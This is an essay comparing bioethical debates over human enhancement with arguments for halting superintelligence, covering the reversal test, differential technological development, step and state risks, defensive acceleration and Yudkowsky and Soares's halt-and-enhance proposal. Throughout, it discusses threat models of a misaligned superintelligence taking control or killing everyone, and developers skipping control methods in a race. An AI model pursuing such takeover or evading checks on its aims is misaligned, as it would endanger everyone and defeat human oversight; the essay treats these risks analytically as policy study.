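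Enhancement and superintelligence differ most in how easily people could recover from a mistake. When electricity first came into homes, many people died because wires had no insulation or because they tried to light a socket with a match. Browne and Clarke note that these dangers shrank quickly as people learned, unlike the damage from the rabbits and cane toads that settlers brought to Australia. Browne and Clarke would test enhancements in small controlled trials, so that few people would suffer from a mistake and researchers might learn how to reverse it. A child in a failed trial of germline editing could suffer for life, which is a serious objection to starting too soon, but the researchers could then stop the trials. AI developers can run similar trials on weak systems, but a system that could take over the world might do so during its first trial unless they could contain it.

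The difference in scale is less clear. Browne and Clarke concede that some harms appear only when many people use an enhancement, and that no small trial would reveal them. A bioconservative could make a good argument from this, since a choice that is harmless in one family might damage a society in which every family made it. A gene would also be hard to remove from a population once it had spread. But it would take generations to spread, whereas a single superintelligence might affect everyone much faster.

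Germline editing and superintelligence differ least on consent. A child cannot consent to being edited, and some critics, including the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, have seen germline editing as a tyranny of the living over the unborn. Bostrom and Ord reply that parents already influence their children's traits when they choose a partner, postpone a pregnancy or take folic acid, and ask whether it would be better if parents had less influence. Children don't consent to unedited genes either. Most of the people superintelligence would endanger are alive now and could refuse, but developers have not asked them. Both technologies therefore impose risks on people who have not agreed to them, though superintelligence could harm those people far more.

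So a bioconservative can give the safety researcher's answer, and a transhumanist who accepts it for AI cannot dismiss it as bias for embryos. The answer justifies delaying embryo editing until it is safe enough to try on a few embryos, and then running small trials. It doesn't justify the broad, indefinite bans that many bioconservatives wanted.

### Criticism of the test

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify the burden of proof they impose, miss one way of meeting it, and overestimate how many cases their test is useful in. The test has one such limit when applied to AI, because the result depends on which variable is chosen. Suppose the variable is the gap in ability between the most capable agent and everyone else, instead of the greatest intelligence on Earth. An advocate of a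 halt can then pass easily by saying that a wider gap would be dangerous and a narrower one welcome.

Bostrom and Ord also expected their opponents to accuse them of a bias in favour of the new. *Biases in bioethics*, a review of how reasoning in the field goes wrong, lists "progress bias" as well as status quo bias. The reversal test cannot detect progress bias, because the test applies only to people who reject a change.

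Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that preferring something because it is the status quo can be rational. Nebel relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing things of value even when we could replace them with something as good or better. For example, in the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept the family he lost. An opponent of cognitive enhancement could similarly argue that it would damage an existing way of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, since the reasons for enhancement might still be stronger.

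An advocate of a halt could answer the charge of irrational bias by arguing that even a friendly superintelligence would end ways of life that people value. But the advocate would then be objecting to superintelligence even if it were safe, and for a reason that also applies to radical human enhancement.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, doubt that Cohen's principle supports a sweeping objection to enhancement. Cohen found it ghastly to imagine a man replacing his flesh bit by bit with perfect artificial parts, and he did not want to remove all our bad traits, because he thought they helped make us the creatures we cherish. But he accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacing something valuable, as long as we regretted the loss. Pugh and colleagues conclude that his arguments may limit how people should enhance themselves but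 don't rule out enhancement.

### Keeping the human condition for good

A few people have considered keeping humanity as it is permanently, without enhancement or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. described a future in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than ten thousand years. Nobody builds AGI or copies a mind into a computer, and everyone dies within about a hundred years of being born. H.F. argued that the best way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it, and asked why people who fear AI don't simply accept the human condition. H.F. noted that even Yudkowsky would not say that AGI should never exist.

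This view does badly on the reversal test. If it would be bad for people to live much longer than a hundred years, would it be good for them all to die by fifty? If not, why is a hundred about right? In its report *Beyond Therapy*, Kass's bioethics council asked whether modern medicine had already made lives too long, but then said that it would not favour shortening them and did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject there. *Normal Human Variation*, a paper in defence of enhancement, argues that blind influences such as evolution largely set our natural traits, and that these traits are unlikely to be at the best level by our own values. On this view, insisting without a strong argument that things are best as they are is an obvious case of status quo bias.

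Fear of hostile AI is a reason to avoid AGI, but not longer lives. The safety researcher's answer about present knowledge can justify a halt for ten thousand years only if nobody could learn anything useful in that time. Cohen's principle is a better defence, because it doesn't require the human condition to be the best possible. But people are valuable things that already exist, so, as Pugh and colleagues point out, the principle gives us a reason to extend their lives rather than replace them with a new generation. It therefore favours the life extension that H.F.'s future leaves out.

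H.F. later dropped the idea because permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic. A halt that began as temporary could still last much longer than its supporters intended. After thirty years, people would be used to a world without superintelligence, and many would prefer it for that reason, just as the Californian customers preferred whatever electricity service they already had. One way to check for this bias would be to ask people who wanted to keep the ban whether they would introduce it if it did not already exist, given what researchers had learned by then.

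## Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

A temporary halt to superintelligence is worth having only if people use the time well, and its advocates hope researchers will spend it learning how to make superintelligence safe. They rely on an idea that transhumanists were already discussing in 2002, that people may be unable to prevent a dangerous technology forever but can sometimes make sure that the protection against it comes first.

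### From nanobots to superintelligence

Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought governments probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban can be fully enforced in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could kill everyone. So he proposed influencing the speed and order of inventions, so that vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs arrive before new biological weapons, and defences against nanobots arrive before the nanobots.

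The same paper contains an early argument for restricting a dangerous technology until defences against it work. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a wide range of structures atom by atom, at a time when dangerous nanobots are much easier to build than defences against them. He would allow the assembler but restrict its uses, with thorough monitoring, until reliable countermeasures were in place. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he would accept a pre-emptive strike on it. Transhumanists who now want enforced limits on AI therefore have a precedent in earlier transhumanist writing.

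In 2002, however, Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up. He thought people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that having it early would reduce other risks. For instance, it could shorten the period in which nanobots existed without defences against them.

Bostrom gives the principle its standard wording in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He writes that we should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", above all any that make an existential catastrophe more likely. We should also speed up helpful technologies, above all any that protect us from such a catastrophe, whether the threat comes from nature or from another invention. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's main arguments, also quotes this wording.

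Bostrom discusses the principle alongside his technological completion conjecture. It predicts that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. Scientists sometimes infer from such a forecast that blocking any line of research is futile. Bostrom observes that they hardly ever use this argument to oppose a budget increase, by telling the government to save its money because foreigners will do the work anyway. He answers that even if a capability is bound to come, it matters when it comes, who develops it and in what circumstances.

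The conjecture supports "not never" because, if it is true, a permanent ban on superintelligence could succeed only by ending research in general. Bostrom's 2002 paper counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, seems to reason in a similar way. Axios reports that its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready. But a forecast that superintelligence will arrive does not show that it should. Someone who accepted the conjecture and dreaded every possible superintelligence would want the longest delay available.

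The forecast is open to doubt. In *Which Future?* (2026), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the number of possible designs grows so fast that almost all possible technologies will never exist, however hard people search. But the conjecture concerns basic capabilities rather than particular designs, so this does not quite refute it. People learned to fly even though they will never build most possible aircraft, and superintelligence looks more like flight than like one model of aircraft. History gives a better reason for doubt. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Some of these may still arrive in a century or two, so they are better evidence that technologies can be delayed for a long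 time than that they can be prevented permanently.

### Risks that grow with time and risks met once

How long to delay depends on what kind of risk people run in the meantime. Bostrom uses the term "state risk" for a risk that grows with the time spent exposed to it. For example, the longer a species stays on one planet, the more likely it is to be hit by a large asteroid. If the chance of disaster is r each year, the chance over t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. A risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 1 percent in a decade and nearly 10 percent in a century.

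A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition does. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where going twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thinks creating superintelligence might be a step risk, at least if it happened quickly. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the final leap took milliseconds or hours.

Delaying superintelligence can lower the risk of launching it, but prolongs exposure to other risks. Suppose, for illustration, that launching a superintelligence today carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, that everything else carries 0.1 percent a year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove those other risks. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. More generally, if p is the launch risk now, q is the launch risk next year,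 and r is the annual risk from everything else, waiting is better when p − q exceeds r(1 − q). Bostrom judged in 2014 that existential catastrophe was very unlikely within a decade if technology stayed as it was, while ten more years of preparation might help a great deal. He makes this comparison on the impersonal view, under which the worth of a choice depends on all the value it leads to, including the lives of possible future people. The comparison doesn't include what the people who die during those ten years would have wanted.

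The comparison also depends on an estimate of present danger, which nobody can measure well. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, reports an argument by Kenzi Amodei that the estimate is too low. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of another civilisation, so some step between a lifeless star system and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extraordinarily hard. If that step lies in our future, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. That something is unlikely to be a hostile superintelligence, which would probably spread through space as visibly as its makers would. Amodei concludes that we should worry more about other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of. Readers of the post replied that an AI could destroy its makers without then spreading through space, and that we may already have passed the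 hard step.

Nielsen has a more concrete reason to think waiting has become riskier. He thinks that, by 2026, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of small groups, at much lower cost than nuclear weapons. But this is a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence, because he also expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such dangers.

### An invented example

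In a hypothetical case with made-up figures, a machine that lets anyone print a virus goes on sale in year 10. Air purifiers good enough to stop an outbreak, and cheap enough for every building, are ready in year 15. Once the printer exists, the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 2 percent in each year without purifiers and 0.1 percent in each year with them.

| Policy | Printer arrives | Purifiers arrive | Chance of catastrophe by year 30 |
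|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 11% |
| Delay the printer by five years | Year 15 | Year 15 | 1.5% |
| Speed up the purifiers by five years | Year 10 | Year 10 | 2.0% |
| Speed up the purifiers by four years | Year 10 | Year 11 | 3.8% |
| Delay both by five years | Year 15 | Year 20 | 10.5% |

Nearly all the danger comes from the five years in which people have printers but no purifiers. Delaying both inventions barely helps because it leaves that gap open, so a general slowdown of technology would be a poor substitute for a selective one. Delaying the printer is slightly safer than speeding up the purifiers, because people then live with printers for fewer years. But they also go without the printer's benefits, such as new vaccines, for five more years, and every manufacturer has to comply. Speeding up the purifiers requires only money and some engineers who succeed.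 A government could also close the gap by combining a shorter delay of the printer with a smaller speedup of the purifiers.

The example changes if the printer is replaced by a superintelligence that its makers will launch once, in year 10. The launch carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody can check the system's aims, and 3 percent if somebody can. Bringing the checking method forward from year 15 to year 11 would not make this launch any safer, although the same improvement removed most of the danger from the virus printer. A safeguard against a step risk has to be ready when the step is taken. Since nobody can reliably predict when the launch will happen, making it wait for the safeguard is safer than picking a date. This favours a conditional moratorium, such as Ord's, over a delay to a fixed year.

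### Whether cleverer people would reduce the danger

The principle does not automatically favour human enhancement, because cleverer people would develop dangerous technologies faster as well as safeguards. In chapter 14, Bostrom imagines a device that accelerates everything equally, which would change only when events happen. Cognitive enhancement therefore matters only if it speeds up some kinds of progress more than others.

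He thinks this depends on the preparation a danger requires. Suppose people are going to invent a weapon that gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They would need to learn how to avoid war, which might take generations of building institutions and recovering from smaller conflicts. Cleverer inventors would build the weapon sooner, but people wouldn't learn to avoid war much faster. Aligning a superintelligence seems to him a different sort of problem. Nobody can gain direct experience of an intelligence explosion until it is too late, so the work requires foresight and theory. If superintelligence arrived in half the time only because people were thinking twice as fast, they would have done just as much thinking about safety by then.

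Bostrom tentatively concluded that cognitive enhancement would, on balance, reduce the risk from AI. He argued that trial and error helps people build AI, whereas alignment depends more on exceptional intellect, so smarter people would speed up work on alignment more than work on AI itself. They would also be more likely to see that alignment was important. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected enhancement to be harmful on balance and pointed out that smarter people are not necessarily more rational. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* adds that enhancement is itself a possible route to superintelligence, which is another reason to go slowly.

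Bostrom's point about trial and error looks weaker now than in 2014. Alignment researchers spend much of their time running experiments on trained systems, and greater intelligence cannot fully replace the hardware or the months they require. If safety work and development are both largely experimental, enhancement may speed them up about equally.

An effective halt would strengthen the case for enhancement, because cleverer people could then work on alignment without bringing superintelligence closer. Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of engineering geniuses therefore makes more sense with a worldwide ban than without one.

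### Moral enhancement first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want more human enhancement, but they have argued that cognitive enhancement should wait. They made the case in a 2008 paper and later in a book, *Unfit for the Future*. They fear that perhaps millions of people will be able to destroy the world in this century, whereas only a few states could in the middle of the twentieth. Cognitive enhancement would accelerate science and so give new means of destruction to the small minority who would use them.

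Their argument holds even if very few people are wicked. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy the world if he could. If a hundred thousand people have the ability, there is about a 1 percent chance that any of them would use it. If a hundred million have it, about ten of them would. Improving the average person's judgement would not help much unless the judgement of those ten improved too.

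Persson and Savulescu therefore call for moral enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or other biological means to make people more altruistic and just. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, infer that if safe and effective moral enhancement is a long way off, we have at least one good reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement until it arrives.

This argument has the same structure as the case for halting superintelligence, with a danger, a safeguard that isn't ready and a condition for going ahead. It shows that supporters of enhancement can favor delay in enhancing people as well as in building machines. But it is hard for a transhumanist to accept, because it makes one person's freedom to become cleverer depend on the character of strangers. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) notes that Persson and Savulescu also think moral enhancement may be morally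 mandatory, which is hard to reconcile with letting people choose their own enhancements.

John Harris, a British philosopher who has long defended enhancement, replied that their proposal would delay cognitive progress that saves lives. If a treatment would help a scientist cure a disease five years sooner, delaying the treatment would mean that patients die who could have been saved. Harris also objected to moral enhancement itself, because he thought that making people unable to choose wrongly would take away the freedom that gives their good choices moral value. His objection about delay applies just as well to a halt on AI, but his objection about freedom does not, because closing a data centre does not require altering anyone's motives.

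Other critics doubted that anyone could satisfy the condition. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that dramatic moral enhancement may need the very scientific progress that cognitive enhancement would accelerate. Gordon and Ragonese extend Harris's worry, arguing that the proposal also threatens the development of moral enhancement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* goes further and argues that no one can pursue the two separately, because making someone a better thinker partly means aiming at moral goods. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, objects that the failings that make moral enhancement necessary would also stop us from carrying it out.

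A halt on AI could face a similar problem. If researchers can learn to align powerful systems only by studying them, a ban on such systems might prevent the discovery needed to lift it. The limit on AI capability would have to allow useful research and still be safe, and nobody knows whether such a limit exists. Andersson's objection is less serious for AI, because governments too selfish to care about humanity could still sign a treaty to avoid their own destruction, whereas Persson and Savulescu's proposal requires people to become less selfish.

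### Telling protection from danger

People can apply the principle only if they know which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found that well-informed people often think this is obvious but give opposite answers. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they could help people keep up with superintelligent machines. But companies or governments might use the devices to dominate the people who wear them. Similarly, a missile shield protects a country from attack, but it may also let that country strike first without fearing retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends surveillance to enforce rules, but Nielsen expects that surveillance will, by default, make the world more dangerous.

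In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that any deep understanding of nature is dual-use, meaning people can apply it to good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms, left viruses that infect humans and other complex life out of its training data. Nielsen thinks further training could easily undo this precaution. Some companies would have a good reason to undo it, since gene therapies use viruses that can enter human cells.

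Alignment research has the same problem. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid abuse makes it safer, but it also makes it a product customers will pay for. Nielsen believes that nearly all the alignment work at leading AI companies serves their business goals in this way and so helps accelerate AI. If he is right, the main protective technology in the argument for a halt has been speeding up the technology it is meant to protect us from. A halt would weaken this effect, because companies could no longer use the extra revenue to build a superintelligence.

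Bostrom had already described a related difficulty he calls a technology coupling. Some people hope that copying human minds into computers would be a safer route to machine intelligence than designing it from scratch. But engineers working on copying brains might first learn how to build the most dangerous option, an AI that uses a few of the brain's methods but has none of the human values that made the route attractive.

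The principle still gives clear advice about some projects, such as air purifiers or fire-resistant materials. Its advice is much less clear for whole fields such as neuroscience, on which transhumanist hopes mostly depend.

### Poor forecasts

Even if people agree on which technologies are protective, they may be wrong about which will come first. In 2002, for example, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly to protect the world from nanobots. More than twenty years later, nobody has built a self-replicating nanobot, and AI has become the leading worry of the same group of thinkers. Had governments followed his advice vigorously, they would have sped up the development of dangerous AI partly to guard against nanobots that still do not exist.

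Nielsen wonders whether people call a technology protective simply because some other danger is on their minds. In 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence. He suggests that independent evaluators from different backgrounds should keep re-examining such judgements, perhaps using prediction markets. Experts can be badly wrong even about a device they built. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they thought one of its ingredients was inert.

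By 2014, Bostrom had changed his mind about the value of an early superintelligence. He still thought it should come before advanced nanotechnology, since it could reduce the risks from nanotechnology and not the other way round. But he now saw several strong reasons to expect superintelligence to become less risky over the following decades, which could justify slowing it down. The revision is sensible, though it shows how much the principle's implications can depend on a single estimate.

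A conditional halt requires less foresight than an ordered list of inventions. Its supporters have to recognise a working safeguard, which is difficult, but they do not have to know when alignment will be solved or whether nanobots will come first.

### Rivals who do not wait

Slowing down may also be pointless if others carry on. Bostrom describes a technology that slightly benefits the country that invents it but does greater harm to everybody. A government that expects someone else to invent it will suffer the harm anyway, so it might as well take the benefit. In AI, the most familiar version of this argument is that safety advocates would mostly slow down the United States and leave the lead to people elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* sets out this argument before considering whether it is right. A voluntary slowdown can fail even without a hostile rival, because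 if ten developers each estimate the danger for themselves, the most optimistic one determines whether the technology is built.

Competition also interferes with the protective side of the principle. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that developers in a race may spend less on safety research and be less willing to accept delays for testing. Developers may also leave available control methods unused if they require a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse.

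Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly in 2002, because a ban, like the locks on a house, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. Nielsen suggests that public opposition delayed or prevented some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive, without any law forbidding them.

Bostrom thought bans were especially hard to enforce on technologies that do not need rare materials or large factories. The most powerful AI systems, however, depend on advanced chips, and the machines for making those chips come from one Dutch company, ASML. Nielsen notes that in 2018 the United States began pressing ASML to restrict its sales to China, and he thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. So governments could enforce a limit on AI much more easily than a limit on nanobots. This may not last, because small teams often outperform the largest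 AI systems within a few years of their release, as Nielsen also points out.

### Defensive acceleration and the supply of safety

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed the protective half of the principle in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called his approach defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in contrast to "e/acc", whose supporters want to speed up technology in general. He favours vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and better ways of checking information. He prefers defences that work without a powerful authority to run them, because he fears concentrated power as well as AI. Other supporters apply the idea to AI itself and want faster progress on tools for testing, understanding and confining powerful systems.

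Defensive acceleration attracts people who distrust prohibitions, because defences such as air purifiers can be built without agreement among the world's governments. Its supporters include some who sympathise with the proactionary principle, a transhumanist rule that puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict a technology. But speeding up defences works best against dangers that develop gradually. If a superintelligence could take control soon after its launch, a defence that was almost ready would be no use. Buterin seems to recognise this limit. In 2025 he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

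In his essays, Nielsen asks who will pay for protection. When customers notice failures at once, companies provide a lot of safety without being told to. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because crashes are so bad for business. Companies provide much less safety when the harm appears slowly or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. Nielsen expects many of the harms of superintelligence to be like this. Governments that want to change the order in which technologies arrive should therefore fund the protection that companies have little reason to provide.

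He also doubts that aligned AI would be enough. People prevent fires with fire codes, alarms and better materials rather than a safe match, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures. An obedient superintelligence could still help its owner find what Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and inexpensive way for a small group to do catastrophic damage. If so, "until alignment is solved" is too weak a condition for ending a halt. People would also have to strengthen the world's defences, which would be much harder. Nielsen thinks every civilisation will have to keep working on safety for as long as it lasts, so anyone who demanded complete protection before going ahead would in practice be asking for a permanent ban.

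Nielsen has the same doubts about making humans more powerful. He argues that brain implants and other kinds of intelligence augmentation might help people resist a rogue AI but might also create new opportunities for misuse. In 2026 he still could not say whether they would make the underlying problem better or worse. The answer may depend on the method, because brain implants could spread as fast as surgeons could fit them, while gene-edited children would take years to grow up.

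## Yudkowsky and Soares: stop AI and enhance humans first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of advanced AI everywhere. During the halt, they would like scientists to make some people much more intelligent, so that those people can work out how to build a safe superintelligence. Transhumanists used to resist bans of this kind, and the plan also needs enhancement technology that bioconservatives wanted to ban. Yudkowsky once rejected both parts of the plan.

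### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky grew up believing that people who wanted to regulate technology were usually wrong. In *Raised in Technophilia*, an autobiographical essay on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls his father saying that if the present system had been in place a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He still thinks there was evidence for this attitude. He cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones.

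By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument that building a superintelligence must be the right thing to do, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that people had argued about the meaning of life for so long that the question was probably too hard for them, so they needed a superintelligence to answer it. If life had no meaning, no choice was better than any other, so that possibility could be left out of the decision. Anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity had to think either that this would be right or that nothing was right, and neither was a reason against building it. Yudkowsky now thinks the argument had more flaws than he could count. The main one was an unstated assumption that whatever reasoning compels a mind to act must be what people mean by "right". On that assumption, any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover morality and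 obey it.

He acted on this belief. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) described the technologies and efforts that would take the world from the present to a smarter-than-human intelligence. That year he also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the same belief. Its chief executive explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders were in a hurry because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

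In 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky heard fellow enthusiasts claim that it would be easy to defend against nanotechnology. He realised that they were wrong and that everyone's survival was at stake. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so he kept pursuing AI, now to protect humanity. Bostrom gave similar advice in 2002.

Two later realisations did change it. While working out how to give an AI a morality, Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong to think that intelligence implies morality. A mind can be excellent at reaching its goals without having goals that anyone else would call good. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he gives the example of a machine whose only goal is paperclips. It makes no error of reasoning when it prefers a world with more of them, because it is not trying to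 work out what it should do in our sense of "should".

Yudkowsky also came to see risk differently. He had argued for years that going ahead was the best option available. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 and seeing that his early designs, so far as they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. He realised that the best available option could still be fatal, however good the arguments for it, because "Nature was allowed to kill me". The only policy that would have saved him while he was still ignorant was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe.

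If that policy applied to every technology, it would be as restrictive as anything the bioconservatives wanted, and the younger Yudkowsky would have despised it. He could still defend it for superintelligence alone by arguing that a fatal mistake would leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky did not ask for a halt in 2002. For most of the next two decades, he hoped that someone would design a safe superintelligence before anyone built an unsafe one. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) classified strategies by how many people would have to cooperate. He thought that halting a technology tended to require everyone's cooperation, which he considered impossible. He told Horgan that even if he were king of the world, he could not think of a reasonable law that would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers.

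Yudkowsky changed his mind about a halt because the alternatives looked worse and the political prospects for one seemed to have improved. The MIRI update reports that Soares had judged the institute's main research effort largely a failure by the end of 2020. In 2023, GPT-4 impressed some of the institute's staff more than they had expected, and they were also surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took warnings of extinction. That March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs.

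Collier complains that the underlying argument has hardly changed since 2008, although AI has changed completely. Yudkowsky used to imagine AI as hand-coded programs, and for years he doubted that neural networks, the basis of today's systems, would achieve much. He has admitted that this was a mistake, but he reaches the same conclusion about neural networks as he did about hand-coded programs. Her complaint is a good reason to doubt his confidence. It is also evidence against the suspicion that he gave up transhumanism when he became afraid of AI, because he was a transhumanist and feared AI at the same time.

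### Transhumanism without special cases

Yudkowsky's clearest defence of transhumanism is *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, from 2007, more than four years after he became afraid of AI. He asks whether you should save an unconscious six-year-old girl lying on a railway track, and whether it is good to cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating disease. Anyone who says yes probably believes that life and health are good. He then asks about a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old who is starting to feel slightly sick. He argues that anyone who thinks life stops being good at some age should name the age and explain why.

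Yudkowsky treats intelligence the same way. Suppose a boy with an IQ of 120 is about to lose ten points to lead poisoning or a brain disease, and his sister already has an IQ of 110. If it is good to protect the boy, it should be good to raise his sister's IQ to 120, provided the treatment has no bad side effects. This is close to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, but with one family in place of a whole population. Yudkowsky accepts no upper limit on lifespan or intelligence. He says that someone who can save a life should do so, no matter when the technology was invented.

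A halt on superintelligence looks like the sort of special case Yudkowsky ruled out, since a safe superintelligence could save more lives than any drug. But his essay is about whether a long and healthy life is desirable if it is possible, and it leaves what is possible to experiment. He could reply that he still wants to save everyone's life, and that superintelligence built with present methods would kill them all. That reply is consistent, but it depends on his prediction. Someone who thought superintelligence had a good chance of going well could use the same essay to argue for building it sooner.

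Yudkowsky and Soares otherwise still share the hopes of transhumanism. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy because people could take the time to do the job properly, rather than either gambling on the benefits today or losing them for ever.

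MIRI has the same view as an institution. Its 2024 communications strategy has the heading "Shut it Down" and aims to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide. In a footnote to that heading, MIRI writes that failing to build smarter-than-human systems "someday" would be tragic, and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". A politician who read only the main text could reasonably think that MIRI wanted a permanent ban.

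The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives two conditions for ending the halt. People's understanding of these systems, and their justified confidence in that understanding, must have changed drastically, and they must be able to keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. The update admits that regulators may find it hard to tell when the first condition has been met. Soares argues that researchers should stop trying to build general AI from scratch and instead pursue human enhancement or copies of human brains, which he says carry much lower risks and have much clearer criteria for success. For example, an official can more easily judge whether a treatment has made a volunteer smarter than whether a new kind of mind is safe.

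### What they offer people who are dying now

People who are old or ill may not live to see the end of a long halt. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence built today would kill those people along with everyone else, so racing to build one would not save them. They recommend three alternatives that do not require superintelligence. Ordinary biomedical research can continue, including work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Narrow AI systems, which handle one kind of problem, can speed up that research. People who die before a cure arrives can have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine will revive them.

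The first two would help some patients, though nobody knows how many or how soon. Narrow AI is also hard to separate from the dangerous kind, because a system that can run a biology research programme may need much of the general ability the halt is meant to prevent.

Brain preservation is the most speculative of the three, since nobody has revived a preserved person. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. The offer therefore depends on the "someday" in MIRI's footnote. If the halt became permanent, preserved people could be revived only if researchers found a way without such an AI, and they might never find one. A transhumanist who accepts preservation as compensation for the delay therefore has a strong personal reason to want the halt to end.

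They also point out that nobody has asked the dying whether they want to put their families in danger for the chance of a cure. They report that some advocates of rapid AI development privately admit they would risk every life on the planet for a small chance of their own immortality. Yudkowsky and Soares call this villainy and advise these people to sign up for brain preservation as well.

### Why enhance people first

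In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the alignment problem is probably solvable but far beyond today's researchers. They worry most that researchers cannot tell when they have failed. They compare the field with alchemy, whose practitioners believed they had learned to make gold and were reliably wrong. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone before anybody could correct it.

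Many AI companies hope that AI systems will solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve what the best human scientists cannot would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposal was safe. They would rather have cleverer people solve it. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. People "one or two steps" beyond him might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people could design a superintelligence that they understood, instead of growing one by training.

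Yudkowsky and Soares would trust these people because humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced researcher would have the same kind of brain and emotions as the rest of us, and even the cleverest people share our basic concern for others. They set three conditions: the researchers should be visibly altruistic before they start, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in an institution with good incentives. A slow increase would give colleagues the chance to notice if someone's values were changing.

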